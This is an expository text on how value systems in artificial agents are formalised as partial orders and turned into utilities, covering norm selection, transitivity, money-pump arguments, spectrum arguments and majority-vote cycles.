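# Partial orders and utility representations of value systems in artificial agents

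## Values, norms and the vocabulary of preference orders

In research on artificial agents, a value system is a set of values, such as safety, privacy or fairness, together with an order of importance among them. Researchers use value systems to choose rules for groups of software agents and to steer or describe the choices of a single agent. The order is often partial, meaning it leaves some pairs of values unranked. For example, a hospital might rank patient safety above both privacy and thrift without ranking privacy against thrift. Software that must choose among options usually works with numbers, so someone has to convert the order into utilities. This conversion can add comparisons that were not in the original order or lose some that were. Identifying when this happens requires a fairly exact idea of what a value is and what kinds of order there are.

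### Values, norms, goals and preferences

The idea of a value comes mostly from psychology, particularly the work of Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) lists six features that all values share, two of which matter most for artificial agents. Values serve as standards, in that people judge an action, a policy or a person by the possible consequences for the values they cherish. People also order their values by importance, and each person has a characteristic system of priorities. The other four features are that values carry feeling, refer to desirable goals, apply beyond particular situations, and guide action through their relative importance, since almost any action bears on more than one of them. The order of importance matters mainly when something a person is considering has conflicting implications for two values, and Schwartz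 adds that people rarely notice their values until then.

Schwartz's theory also names ten broad values, including security, conformity, self-direction and benevolence, and arranges them in a circle according to which ones conflict and which are compatible. The circle does not rank the values by importance, so two people with opposite priorities can share it. Researchers who work on agents tend to borrow the concept of a value but not the list of ten; their examples include civility, timeliness and free movement.

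Schwartz distinguishes norms from values by their narrower scope, since norms usually concern specific actions, objects or situations. In multi-agent systems, where several agents act in a shared environment, a norm permits, requires or forbids an action for agents in some role, sometimes under a stated condition. For example, "drivers must give way to ambulances" is a norm, while safety is a value.

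The connection between values and norms is not fully settled. *Value-aligned norm selection* (Serramia Amoros, 2021) connects them through actions. Norms regulate actions, and values are the basis for judging whether performing or skipping an action is good or bad. Skipping an action can go against a value, as when a passer-by fails to show solidarity by doing nothing at the scene of an accident. A single norm can also promote one value and demote another. In the dissertation's example, an agent on its way to work finds garbage in its path. A norm that permits it to throw the garbage aside promotes timeliness but demotes civility, since the garbage may hit somebody.

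*Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, a position paper on building values into software, instead connects norms to values through outcomes, so that a norm is moral only to the extent that its effects on the society agree with the members' values. The two accounts can classify the same norm differently. Suppose an airport requires every traveller to pass a security check, and the queues become dangerously crowded. Passing the check is still good by the standard of safety and skipping it is still bad, so the norm promotes safety on the first account, but it may not on the second, which also counts the effects of the crowding.

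Values are harder to distinguish from goals, since Schwartz himself describes values as referring to desirable goals. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* distinguishes them by level of abstraction. A designer cannot program "safety" directly, but can program a goal that represents safety in a particular context, such as a low number of injuries per month. Unlike with goals in ordinary planning software, the agent never finishes pursuing these goals and satisfies them by degrees, preferably on a bounded scale from complete neglect to perfect compliance.

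A preference compares two things, typically two outcomes, as when a traveller would rather have a short queue than a thorough search. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the notion a central role in moral philosophy, decision theory and economics, and notes that these disciplines analyse it differently. A value is a standard that can supply the reason for such a preference. The literature on agents also speaks of preferences *over values*, meaning the order among the standards themselves, and the two uses are easily confused. Knowing that a traveller puts safety above free movement does not tell us which of two airports she prefers if one is slightly safer and the other far quicker to get through. We would also need to know how far each option serves each value, which some researchers express as a support rate between −1 and 1, and how she trades one value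 against the other.

### Four properties and four kinds of order

The notation x ⪰ y means "x is at least as important as y". Every kind of order that comes up later can be defined using four properties that such a relation may have.

- Reflexive: x ⪰ x for every item x. Every suitcase weighs at least as much as itself.
- Transitive: if x ⪰ y and y ⪰ z, then x ⪰ z. If Ann is older than Bea and Bea is older than Carl, Ann is older than Carl. (Friendship has no such property, as anyone who has mixed two groups of friends knows.)
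- Antisymmetric: if x ⪰ y and y ⪰ x, then x and y are the same item. When each of two words comes no later in the dictionary than the other, they are one word. Suitcases compared by weight fail this test, since two different suitcases can both weigh twenty kilos.
- Complete, or total: for any x and y, either x ⪰ y or y ⪰ x. Of any two people, one is at least as tall as the other.

The relation ⪰ is enough to define every other comparison between x and y. If x ⪰ y holds and y ⪰ x does not, x is strictly more important than y. If both hold, the two are tied. If neither holds, they are incomparable, which differs from a tie even though neither is strictly more important in either case.

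| Kind of order | Properties | Ties between different items | Unranked pairs | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preorder | reflexive, transitive | allowed | allowed | hotels, where one is at least as good as another if it costs no more and has at least as many stars |
| Partial order | reflexive, transitive, antisymmetric | none | allowed | people by descent, each person counting as their own ancestor |
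| Weak order, or ranking | reflexive, transitive, complete | allowed | none | people by height |
| Linear order | reflexive, transitive, antisymmetric, complete | none | none | words in a dictionary |

Two values, such as safety and free movement, are enough to show how these orders differ. They have four possible preorders: safety first, free movement first, the two tied, or the two unranked. A partial order rules out the tie, a weak order rules out the unranked pair, and a linear order rules out both. Three values have 29 preorders, 19 partial orders, 13 weak orders and 6 linear orders, so a method that requires a linear order excludes most of the positions a person could coherently take.

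Serramia Amoros reserves "partial order" for antisymmetric preorders that are *not* complete. The table follows the more common usage, in which a linear order is a partial order that is also complete.

The choice with the largest consequences is whether to require completeness. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) requires the order among values to be complete, and uses weak orders because they are the least restrictive structure in which any two items can be compared. This requirement is a convenience for the method, which needs an answer for every pair, and not a finding about how people rank values. Economics and Bayesian decision theory commonly assume completeness too, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in many everyday cases we neither have complete preferences nor need them. For example,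 a shopper who knows which of five coats she likes best can buy it without ranking the other four.

An ordinal utility function u assigns each item a number so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ⪰ y. Every weak order on a finite set has one. For example, u can assign each item the number of items that it is at least as important as, including itself. Serramia and colleagues prove a more elaborate case, in which sets of norms receive whole-number scores and one set ranks at least as high as another exactly when its score is at least as large.

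Only the order of ordinal utilities carries information. Suppose safety outranks privacy and privacy outranks thrift. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent this order, and so do 1000, 2 and 1, or any other numbers that decrease in the same sequence. Counting privacy twice gives 4, which is more than the utility of safety on the first scale but far less on the second. Both scales represent the same value order, so the order alone does not determine which is greater. Anyone who adds or averages ordinal utilities is therefore assuming something beyond the order, and has to justify it separately.

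A second limit is that an order with an unranked pair has no ordinal utility function in this exact sense, because a utility function assigns numbers, and any two numbers can be compared. One can still give higher numbers to more important values, but those numbers will also rank, or tie, the pair that the order left open.

### What it means for an agent to hold a value system

People speak of "the agent's values" in at least three different situations, and evidence about one of them may say very little about another.

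*Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* proposes that a team of human designers decide which values matter, choose goals to represent them and store the priorities as a data structure in each agent. When somebody proposes a new norm, the agent predicts what would happen under it and compares the prediction with the stored priorities. Anyone can inspect the priority order, and a gap in it means that the designers left a pair unranked. The paper states explicitly that such an agent handles only goals and priorities and does not understand the values as abstract ideas, so they remain human values.

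An agent can also learn a value system from people, for instance from many actions that people have approved or disapproved and labelled with the values at stake. The learned order is an estimate of somebody's actual priorities, so it can be wrong in a way that a written order cannot. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* raises two objections to this kind of learning. First, the goal behind each example stays implicit, possibly unknown even to the designer, which makes the resulting system hard to control. Second, one action can honour some values and neglect others, each to a different degree, so clean labels are difficult to produce. The paper favours writing values in, but neither objection seems decisive to a reader who doesn't already share that preference, because designers who write a priority list by hand face the same overlapping values at an earlier stage. Learning does make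 gaps in the order harder to interpret, because two values may be left unranked either because the people don't rank them or because there were too few examples.

Observers can also ascribe a value system to an agent based on its choices, without claiming anything about what the agent stores. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* imagines a simulation in which agents start with random goals and the successful ones reproduce. Some goals survive, though no designer picked them. According to the paper, only humans can make the interpretive step from "these agents pursue this goal" to "these agents value that".

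The same paper's account of bargaining contains a purer case of ascription. Agents with different priorities negotiate and settle on a set of norms that is, in general, ideal for none of them. The paper suggests using "the social values of the community" for the value system of an imaginary further agent for whom those norms would be ideal. No actual member needs to have this value system in memory. The paper leaves open whether such an agent always exists and whether there is only one. The second question is the difficult one for ascription generally, because several value orders may fit the same choices equally well.

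The value order written into an agent can differ from the order an observer would infer from its behaviour. A delivery robot with safety written above punctuality may still run red lights because its planner underestimates the risk, and someone who sees only the driving would infer that it ranks punctuality above safety.

### The border-control example

Serramia and colleagues work through an example small enough to check by hand, which makes it useful for testing formulas. A country has to decide which of seven candidate norms to apply at its airport borders. The example involves two values.

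| Norm | Content | Value it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| n1 | permits everyone to cross the border | free movement |
| n2 | obliges everyone to show an identity card | safety |
| n3 | obliges everyone to show a passport | safety |
| n4 | obliges everyone to pass a security check | safety |
| n5 | obliges everyone to fill in a customs form | safety |
| n6 | obliges foreign travellers to fill in a customs form | safety |
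| n7 | obliges local travellers to fill in a customs form | safety |

Three relations hold among the norms. Two norms are *exclusive* when a regulator cannot enact both at once. Norm n1 is exclusive with each of the other six if it is read as permission to cross unconditionally; a bare permission to cross would be compatible with a duty to show a passport. Two norms are *substitutable* when either can replace the other, as with n2 and n3, which require alternative documents. One norm *generalises* another when it covers everything the other covers, and more, as n5 does for both n6 and n7.

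A norm system is any set of norms that a regulator might put in force together. It is sound if its norms neither conflict nor repeat one another. A sound system contains no exclusive pair, no substitutable pair and no norm alongside one that generalises it. It also doesn't contain all the direct special cases of a norm that has two or more. This last condition rules out having n6 and n7 together, because they oblige both foreigners and locals to fill in the form, which n5 does alone.

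Seven norms make 2⁷ = 128 possible systems, counting the empty one, and 25 of these are sound. One consists of n1 alone, since no sound system combines n1 with another norm. It is the only sound system that promotes free movement. In the other 24, the regulator can ask for an identity card, a passport or neither (three ways), include the security check or not (two ways), and adopt n5, n6, n7 or no customs rule (four ways). The largest sound systems have three norms each, all promoting safety, and there are six of them.

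Soundness does not depend on the values, so it cannot determine whether the regulator should enact n1 alone or a bundle of up to three safety rules. That choice depends on how the country orders free movement and safety, and on whether three norms for one value may outweigh a single norm for the other.

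## The value system as a set of values with a partial order

A program that chooses between the border rules needs the country's value order in a precise form. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) defines a value system as a pair ⟨V, ⪰⟩, where V is a non-empty set of moral values that a society shares and ⪰ is a partial order over them. The paper assumes that a regulator writes down both on the society's behalf.

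Suppose a city is writing rules for driverless taxis and cares about safety, privacy, fairness and convenience. It ranks safety above both privacy and fairness, and ranks each of those above convenience. By transitivity, safety also ranks above convenience. The city has no view on how privacy ranks against fairness, so it has ranked five of the six pairs of values.

### Where the definition comes from

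The idea of describing a decision-maker by an order of values comes from the study of argument. *Norms and Value Based Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2017) traces it to the philosopher Chaim Perelman, for whom the force of an argument depended partly on the audience. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* turned this into a formal model, using the example of a dispute about income tax. One person wants to raise the tax to promote social equality, and the other objects that society should reward enterprise. Each can accept the other's point and still rank it lower. The model therefore attaches a value to every argument and adds a strict preference relation over the values. An attack on an argument fails only if that argument's value is preferred to the attacking argument's value.

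This relation may leave some pairs of values unranked. If nobody has ranked equality against enterprise, both attacks in the tax dispute succeed, and the values give no reason to choose either side. In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon allowed the same debate to have many audiences, each identified by its preferences between values.

Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, explicitly allow gaps in the ranking. They define an audience as any set of preferences that never ranks two values both ways, even after adding every preference that follows by transitivity. A *specific* audience ranks every pair. An ordinary audience is usually compatible with several specific ones, which are its linear extensions. The city's order has two, one with privacy second and one with fairness second. The paper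 allows gaps on the grounds that people do not enter a debate with a firm ranking of values, and much of the ranking emerges as they argue. If that is right, people can supply a complete order only at the end of a debate, which is too late for a method that requires one at the start.

Complete orders make the computation easier. As long as no cycle of attacking arguments appeals to only one value, a specific audience has exactly one maximal set of arguments that defends itself against every attack, and a program can find it quickly. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009), in *Abstract Argumentation and Values*, define audiences as total orders. Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017), in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, adapted definitions from that chapter to norms. They assumed a total order without ties and listed partial orders as future work, which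 the 2018 paper carried out. The 2018 paper describes its value system as similar to one with a total order that Jieting Luo, John-Jules Meyer and Max Knobbout published in 2017.

Two years later Serramia and colleagues again required completeness, but now allowed ties. They criticised the 2018 method because it requires the regulator to specify *how far* each norm promotes each value, and because its utilities can favour a value that many norms support over a more important value that few support. Neither criticism concerns unranked pairs. The new method needs completeness because it sorts sets of norms into a best class, a second-best class and so on, and compares norms by how often they appear in each. The city's order doesn't provide such a sequence, since privacy and fairness are neither tied nor ranked one above the other.

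Definitions of a value system differ in how they order the values. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) allows an audience to be a partial order on values, while *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) requires it to be a linear order. *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (2022) defines a value system as a finite set of values with a complete preorder. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) uses a list of sets of values, with the most important set first.

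| Work | Ties between values | Unranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bench-Capon and colleagues, 2007 | none | allowed |
| Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2009 | none | none |
| Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2017 | none | none |
| Serramia and colleagues, 2018 | allowed | allowed |
| Serramia and colleagues, 2020 | allowed | none |
| *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, 2022 | allowed | none |

Of these six definitions, only those from 2007 and 2018 can represent the city's order without changing it. The 2017 definition would require the city to choose one of the two linear extensions, and the 2020 definition would also allow a tie between privacy and fairness.

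### Ties and the order of classes

In their 2018 definition, Serramia and colleagues call ⪰ a partial order but say that two different values can be equally preferred, so strictly speaking the relation is a preorder. This small error can matter in practice, because a program that repeatedly moves from a value to one ranked no higher could alternate between two tied values forever.

The standard repair is to order groups of tied values instead of single values.

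1. Put two values in the same class when each is at least as important as the other. Every value then belongs to exactly one class.
2. Rank class A at least as high as class B when a member of A is at least as important as a member of B. It doesn't matter which members one picks. If v ⪰ w, and v′ ties with v while w′ ties with w, then v′ ⪰ v ⪰ w ⪰ w′, so v′ ⪰ w′.
3. If two classes each rank at least as high as the other, their members tie, so they were one class all along. The order over classes is therefore antisymmetric, and it is a true partial order.

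If the city decided that privacy and fairness tie, it would have three classes in a line: safety, then privacy with fairness, then convenience. It currently has four classes of one value each, with privacy and fairness unranked relative to each other. Grouping tied values into classes loses no information. The 2020 paper uses the same construction, but its classes always form a single line because its order is complete.

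### Writing the order as a graph

In the 2018 method, the regulator supplies the order as a graph with a node for each value. An arrow runs from a more preferred value to a less preferred one, and a plain line joins two equally preferred values. Two values are incomparable if no path leads from either one to the other. The graph must not contain a cycle of arrows, since that would rank a value above itself.

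The drawing must also be *congruent*, which means that equally preferred values are ranked the same way against every other value. In the paper's example, an arrow runs from v1 to v3, a line joins v1 and v4, and v2 is unconnected. This drawing is not congruent, because v4 is as important as v1 but has no arrow to v3. Adding an arrow from v4 to v3 makes it congruent.

Read literally, the condition covers only the values below a tied pair, but it needs to cover the values above as well. Suppose the city draws only an arrow from safety to privacy and a line between privacy and fairness. No arrow leaves privacy or fairness, so the condition holds. If the method then replaces the line with an arrow from fairness to privacy, no path leads from safety to fairness, and the city's view that safety matters more than fairness is lost. An arrow from safety to fairness at the start would have prevented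 this.

Serramia and colleagues next replace each line with an arrow to avoid ties between sets of values, and they choose the arrow's direction by a fair coin flip. In their example, the flip places v1 above v4, which gives the sequence v1, v4, v3, with v2 still separate. Each tied value has the same chance of coming first, so the procedure is fair on average. In any single run, though, it ranks one value above another that the regulator considered equally important, and a second run may reverse them.

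Three mutually tied values cause a worse problem. The method orders each of the three pairs by an independent flip, which gives eight equally likely results. Six are linear orders and two are cycles, so the method produces a cycle one time in four. With four mutually tied values, 40 of the 64 results contain a cycle. The rest of the method fails when there is a cycle, because it computes each value's utility by adding a positive number to the utilities of the values immediately below it. Each utility in the cycle would therefore have to be greater than itself.

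Drawing only two of the three lines prevents a cycle, but half the time both arrows point towards the middle value or both point away from it, which leaves the outer two unranked. A simple remedy is to shuffle the whole class at once, so that each of the six orders has a probability of one in six. The regulator could also keep the classes and flip no coins, but some sets of norms would then be tied.

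To generate test cases for the paper's experiments, the researchers randomly gave each pair of values one of four relations: the first preferred, the second preferred, a tie or no relation. They used about one value for every 33 norms, so the smallest tests had about 15 values. If the draws were independent and each relation equally likely, 15 values would contain an average of about 14 three-value cycles before any coin flips and about 48 after them. The paper calls its graphs acyclic but doesn't explain how the researchers prevented cycles. This omission matters less than it would in a study of which norms the method picks, because the experiments measured how long a solver took.

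### Immediate preference

Once the graph has only arrows, the method keeps track of *immediate* preferences. A value w is a child of v if v is more important than w and no third value lies between them. (The published formula doesn't say that the value in between must be a third one. Taken literally, v itself could fill that place, and no value would have any children.)

The city's graph is a diamond, with arrows from safety at the top to privacy and fairness, and from each of those to convenience at the bottom. No arrow runs directly from safety to convenience because privacy and fairness lie between them, so four arrows represent five comparisons. If the city later ranked privacy above fairness, the diamond would become a chain of three arrows.

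### Orders over values and orders over outcomes

The diamond ranks standards, not the policies the city has to choose between. An example from Bench-Capon and Atkinson clearly shows this difference. Trevor and Katie must travel from Liverpool to Paris for a conference, and each can take the train, which is more comfortable, or the plane, which is faster. All four combinations end with both of them in Paris, but they promote different values because the values depend on how each person travels. If an outcome is only the final state, there is just one outcome and nothing to rank.

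Models of this kind therefore represent how actions affect values separately from how the values are ordered. Bench-Capon and Modgil describe a function that labels each move from one state to another as promoting, demoting or neutral towards each value, and *Value-based Practical Reasoning* also separates such a function from the value order. Facts also constrain the choice. Bench-Capon and Atkinson assign factual arguments to a special value, Truth, which every audience must rank first, so the fact of a train strike defeats the argument for taking the train, however much Katie likes comfort.

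A complete set of labels and a value order together do not determine an order over outcomes. Suppose that each taxi policy either promotes or doesn't promote each of the city's four values, and that nothing else about it matters. There are then 16 kinds of policy and 120 pairs to compare. Suppose also that promoting an additional value is an improvement, and that promoting a more important value in place of a less important one is too. These principles are fairly mild, and Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that their scores for sets of norms satisfy similar ones, which they call monotonicity and responsiveness.

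With the city's order, these principles settle 104 of the 120 pairs and leave 16 open. The order does not rank privacy against fairness, and ranking privacy higher would settle six of the 16, including the pair in which one policy promotes only privacy and the other only fairness. The other ten would stay open even though the value order would then be linear. In one of these, one policy promotes only safety and the other promotes both privacy and fairness. Safety outranks each of the two, but the order does not determine whether it outranks them together. Utilities of 6, 3, 2 and 1 for safety, privacy, fairness and convenience respect the order and favor the safety policy by 6 to 5, but lowering safety's utility to 4 also respects the order and favors the other policy by 5 to 4.

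Real policies promote values to different degrees and sometimes demote them, which leaves more room for disagreement. The 2018 paper allows norms to demote values. It claims that its scores are responsive but no longer claims that they are monotonic, since adding a norm can now make a set worse.

Conversely, the available outcomes can be comparable even when two values are unranked. If every policy under consideration serves privacy and fairness equally well, the city can choose a policy without ranking the two values. Some learned systems start from the outcomes, with a weak order over them for each value.

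## Transitivity of value preferences

A value order is transitive if, whenever it ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it also ranks A at least as high as C. For example, if safety strictly outranks privacy and privacy ties with fairness, then safety must strictly outrank fairness.

Some failures of transitivity are easy to repair. A city may have ranked safety above privacy and privacy above fairness but never compared safety with fairness. A program can add the missing comparison, as the graph method does when it counts a path of arrows as a ranking. Adding comparisons does not repair a strict cycle, because transitivity would then require each value in the cycle to outrank itself.

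### What fails in a cycle

Suppose the city ranks safety above privacy because cameras in the taxis deter assaults. It ranks privacy above fairness because checking fares for bias would require passengers' travel records. It ranks fairness above safety because taxis that avoid dangerous roads would leave some districts without service. Each ranking is defensible, but together they form a cycle.

If the city ranks safety above privacy, privacy above fairness, and fairness above safety, the cycle has no top element, because each value is outranked by another. No ordinal utility function can represent these preferences, since it would require u(safety) > u(privacy) > u(fairness) > u(safety), which would make u(safety) greater than itself.

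A program that computes utilities recursively, as in the 2018 method of Serramia and colleagues, never finishes if the preferences form a cycle. For example, computing the utility of safety may require the utility of privacy, which requires the utility of fairness, which in turn requires the utility of safety. If a programmer caps the number of steps, the result depends on the cap.

Treating the three values as tied would remove the cycle and make a utility representation possible, but it would discard all three of the city's strict rankings.

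### The money pump

A program's inability to use a cyclic order is a practical problem. Whether holding such an order is *irrational* is a separate question, and the best-known argument that it is irrational is the money pump. This argument involves trades, so it requires options as well as standards. Suppose three versions of the taxi software are alike except that S serves safety best, P serves privacy best and F serves fairness best. If the city's preferences follow its value order, it prefers S to P, P to F, and F to S.

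The city starts with software S. A supplier offers to replace it with F for a small fee, and the city accepts because it prefers F. The supplier then offers to replace F with P for a second fee, and P with S for a third, and the city accepts both. It now has the software it started with and has paid three fees. In an example from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a professor pays a dean $20 for each of three swaps between job contracts and ends up with the original contract, $60 poorer. The idea goes back to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes.

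The argument needs four premises.

1. The agent will pay for a swap it prefers. If it prefers F to S, there is some fee, perhaps only a cent, at which it still prefers F. Without this premise, the agent could escape by never paying for anything.
2. It does so step after step. Its preferences stay the same throughout, and each choice depends only on the options still open.
3. It is irrational for an agent that knows all the offers in advance to pay for something it could have kept for free.
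4. If certain preferences would force an agent to choose irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational, whether or not the situation ever arises.

Gustafsson says explicitly that the argument is not meant to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. The city could keep its cycle for decades and lose nothing if no supplier exploited it. A designer who cares only about actual losses can therefore reject the fourth premise, but the city's preferences would still have no top element and no utility function.

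### Foresight

The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that an agent who foresees the swaps can refuse to take part. To test this, suppose that only the last swap carries a fee, and let S⁻ be version S with the fee paid. The city prefers S⁻ to P because the fee is small, and it prefers F to S⁻ because it prefers F even to S. It can then use backward induction, which means reasoning backwards from the last offer.

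At the third offer, the city would give up P for S⁻. Accepting P at the second offer would therefore lead to S⁻, while refusing would leave the city with F, so it would refuse. The city therefore accepts F at the first offer, because it prefers F to S. It then keeps F and pays nothing, so the pump fails.

This kind of foresight does not protect against a different sequence of offers. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, describe an exploiter who asks for the money first. The city again starts with S and knows all three offers in advance. Accepting any of them ends the trading.

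| Offer | Result of accepting | What the city expects if it refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: pay a fee to keep S | S⁻ | P | accept |
| Second: swap S for P | P | F | accept |
| Third: swap S for F | F | S | accept |

The table has to be read from the bottom up. The city would take F at the third offer, so its choice at the second is effectively between P and F, and it prefers P. That makes its choice at the first effectively between S⁻ and P, and it prefers S⁻. The city therefore pays to keep software it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

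Rabinowicz (2000) had already devised a pump against such agents in *Money pump with foresight*, in which the exploiter repeats any offer the agent refuses. It assumes that the agent would still trust its own rationality after making an irrational choice, which is doubtful. The newer pump requires only the weaker assumption that an agent that has chosen rationally so far expects to continue doing so. Suppose that refusing the first offer were rational. The city would then rationally take P at the second offer, because it prefers P to waiting for F. But it prefers S⁻ to P, so refusing the first offer was not rational.

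If a one-cent difference never reverses any of the agent's preferences, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can lengthen the sequence until the agent's rational first move is to pay more than a million dollars. Gustafsson's *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable* (2024) restates the case against Schick and cites two recent philosophical works that still rely on the foresight reply. Software that simply takes the best available option at each step is more vulnerable than the city, because even the original pump works on it.

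### Fixed plans and changing menus

An agent could instead plan to refuse every offer and stick to that plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. Rabinowicz accepts that a resolute agent avoids exploitation but argues that rationality does not require agents to be resolute, because rationality applies to actions one at a time. He also questions whether being exploitable proves that an agent is irrational.

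Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice in *Money-Pump Arguments* and rejects all of them as replies to the money pump. If the agent keeps its preferences and acts against them at the third offer, it chooses the option it likes less at that moment. If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, it escapes only by giving up its cyclic preferences, which is what the argument is meant to show it should do. If it makes itself unable to depart from the plan, it uses an option that the original problem did not contain, and one can restore the problem by making that option bad enough.

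The last of these versions is more realistic for software than for people, because a designer can lock a program into a plan before any supplier appears. The lock would prevent the loss, but it would not show that the preferences behind it are reasonable, and the program still could not identify which of the three versions is best.

Another objection is that the apparent cycle may result from careless descriptions of the options. Gustafsson discusses a traveller who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome and prefers Rome to mountaineering, but who chooses mountaineering when the only other option is staying at home, because staying would then be cowardly. Staying at home instead of visiting Rome and staying at home instead of mountaineering are arguably different outcomes, and if they are, the preferences contain no cycle.

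However, describing outcomes more finely can make any sequence of choices consistent. The city, for example, could claim to prefer P to S⁻-when-it-could-have-kept-S. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if an agent may rationally prefer one to the other. The traveller may rationally care about cowardice, but not about the list of alternatives itself. If they still prefer the mountains to staying at home without being a coward, the traveller's preferences are cyclic.

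Much of the argument depends on this restriction. Gustafsson acknowledges that it departs from purely formal decision theory, since it requires a view of what is reasonable to care about. Someone who thinks an agent may care about anything, including the history of its own choices, can resist the conclusion. A more modest version of this objection is often right for value orders. If fairness outranks safety only when the city is deciding which districts to serve, the order should include that condition, because ranking fairness above safety unconditionally would misstate the city's view.

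### When some of the values tie

The money pump works directly only on strict cycles, but transitivity can also fail when some options tie. In another of Gustafsson's examples, a coffee drinker who cares only about taste can't distinguish one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, so each of those pairs ties. But the drinker can distinguish one lump from three, and prefers three.

Value orders built from survey scores can also have intransitive ties. Suppose safety scores 70, privacy 66 and fairness 62, and an analyst counts differences of less than 5 points as ties. Safety ties with privacy and privacy ties with fairness, but safety outranks fairness. The scores alone give a transitive order, so the failure comes from the 5-point margin.

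Gustafsson turns such preferences into a strict cycle with gambles. Suppose somebody draws a red, white or blue ball, and its color determines the number of lumps in the cup.

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| G2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| G3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

G1 is better than G2 if the ball is red, G2 is better than G3 if it is blue, and G3 is better than G1 if it is white. The two gambles in each pair tie if the ball is any other color. An agent that prefers a gamble that is never worse than another and sometimes better must therefore prefer G1 to G2, G2 to G3, and G3 to G1, so the upfront pump applies. A different pump, which needs additional premises, applies to agents that leave some options unranked.

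### Spectrum arguments against transitivity

Some philosophers reply that transitivity is doubtful. Their main evidence comes from *spectrum arguments*, which Stuart Rachels introduced and Larry Temkin developed. *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (Nebel 2018) gives a version with 26 options. Option A is one year of excruciating agony, B is two years of slightly less intense pain, C is four years of pain slightly less intense than B's, and so on. Z is about 34 million (2²⁵) years of something like a hangnail.

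Each option seems worse than the one before it, since doubling the duration outweighs a slight drop in intensity. Transitivity implies that Z is worse than A, but to many people A seems worse. Multiplying intensity by duration would also make Z worse, because Z contains about 34 times as much total pain even if the agony in A is a million times as intense as the hangnail in Z.

In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) reports asking thousands of people to compare a very long life that includes two years of torture and fifteen mosquito bites a month with an equally long life that has sixteen bites a month and no torture. He estimates that well over 95 per cent prefer the life with the extra bite, and that a similar share agree that a slightly more intense pain is better than a slightly milder one that lasts several times as long. These polls were informal, and Temkin advocates the argument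 they support, but the reactions are easy to reproduce.

Temkin used to conclude that "better than" is not transitive. He now claims only that three attractive principles conflict, and he does not know which to give up. The principles are that "better than" is transitive, that a pain is better than a slightly milder one that lasts much longer, and that no number of trivial pains can outweigh a grave one.

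Larry Temkin explains how transitivity could fail by contrasting two views of what makes an outcome good. On the Internal Aspects View, the goodness of an outcome depends only on the outcome itself, so each outcome could in principle have a score, and ranking outcomes by score is transitive. On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter can change with the alternative, so transitivity can fail. For example, total pain might decide between outcomes A and B, while the effect on a whole life decides between A and Z. A designer who gives every outcome one fixed utility has adopted something like the Internal Aspects View.

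Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve's objection to the spectrum argument fails. They argued that the drops in intensity might get smaller and smaller, so that the sequence never reaches a mild pain, as in Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. Carlson replies in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* that we can require every drop to be the same small size, so that the sequence gets from agony to a hangnail in a finite number of steps. It is also implausible that people can distinguish infinitely many levels of pain.

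Nebel gives a stronger reply, which does not assume transitivity. He builds a spectrum that starts with one year of agony and a vast stretch of mild pleasure, and ends with three years of ecstasy and a vast stretch of mild pain. The usual reasoning implies that each option is worse than the one before. The first option seems bad, and anything worse than something bad is itself bad, so every later option must be bad, including the last one, which seems good. Anyone who accepts the spectrum judgments must therefore reject that principle or deny that anything is good or bad.

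That is good evidence that at least one judgment in the spectrum is mistaken, though it doesn't show which one. Nebel tentatively suggests that the argument resembles the sorites paradox, in which one more dollar never seems to make a person rich and yet a billionaire is rich. Small differences in intensity seem negligible at each step but add up. Total utilitarians instead accept that enough mosquito bites would be worse than torture.

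Handfield argues in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that the comparative view of value gives very limited support to intransitivity. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* points out that several solutions to the problem of choosing the best option in a spectrum are available whether or not one accepts transitivity. Spectrum arguments also concern outcomes that vary by degrees along two dimensions. A short list of values such as the city's contains no comparable chain of small steps, so these arguments give little reason to include a cycle in it.

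### How a majority vote can produce a cycle

A regulator can end up with a cyclic order even if everyone it consults has a transitive one. Suppose three residents rank the values as follows.

| Resident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | safety | privacy | fairness |
| Ben | privacy | fairness | safety |
| Cleo | fairness | safety | privacy |

Each row rotates the one above it, as in the table of gambles. The regulator takes a majority vote on each pair.

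- Safety beats privacy by 2 to 1, with Ana and Cleo in favor.
- Privacy beats fairness by 2 to 1, with Ana and Ben in favor.
- Fairness beats safety by 2 to 1, with Ben and Cleo in favor.

The group ranks safety above privacy, privacy above fairness, and fairness above safety. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of voting in the eighteenth century. If three people each pick one of the six linear orders of these values at random, 12 of the 216 combinations (about 5.6 per cent) produce a cycle.

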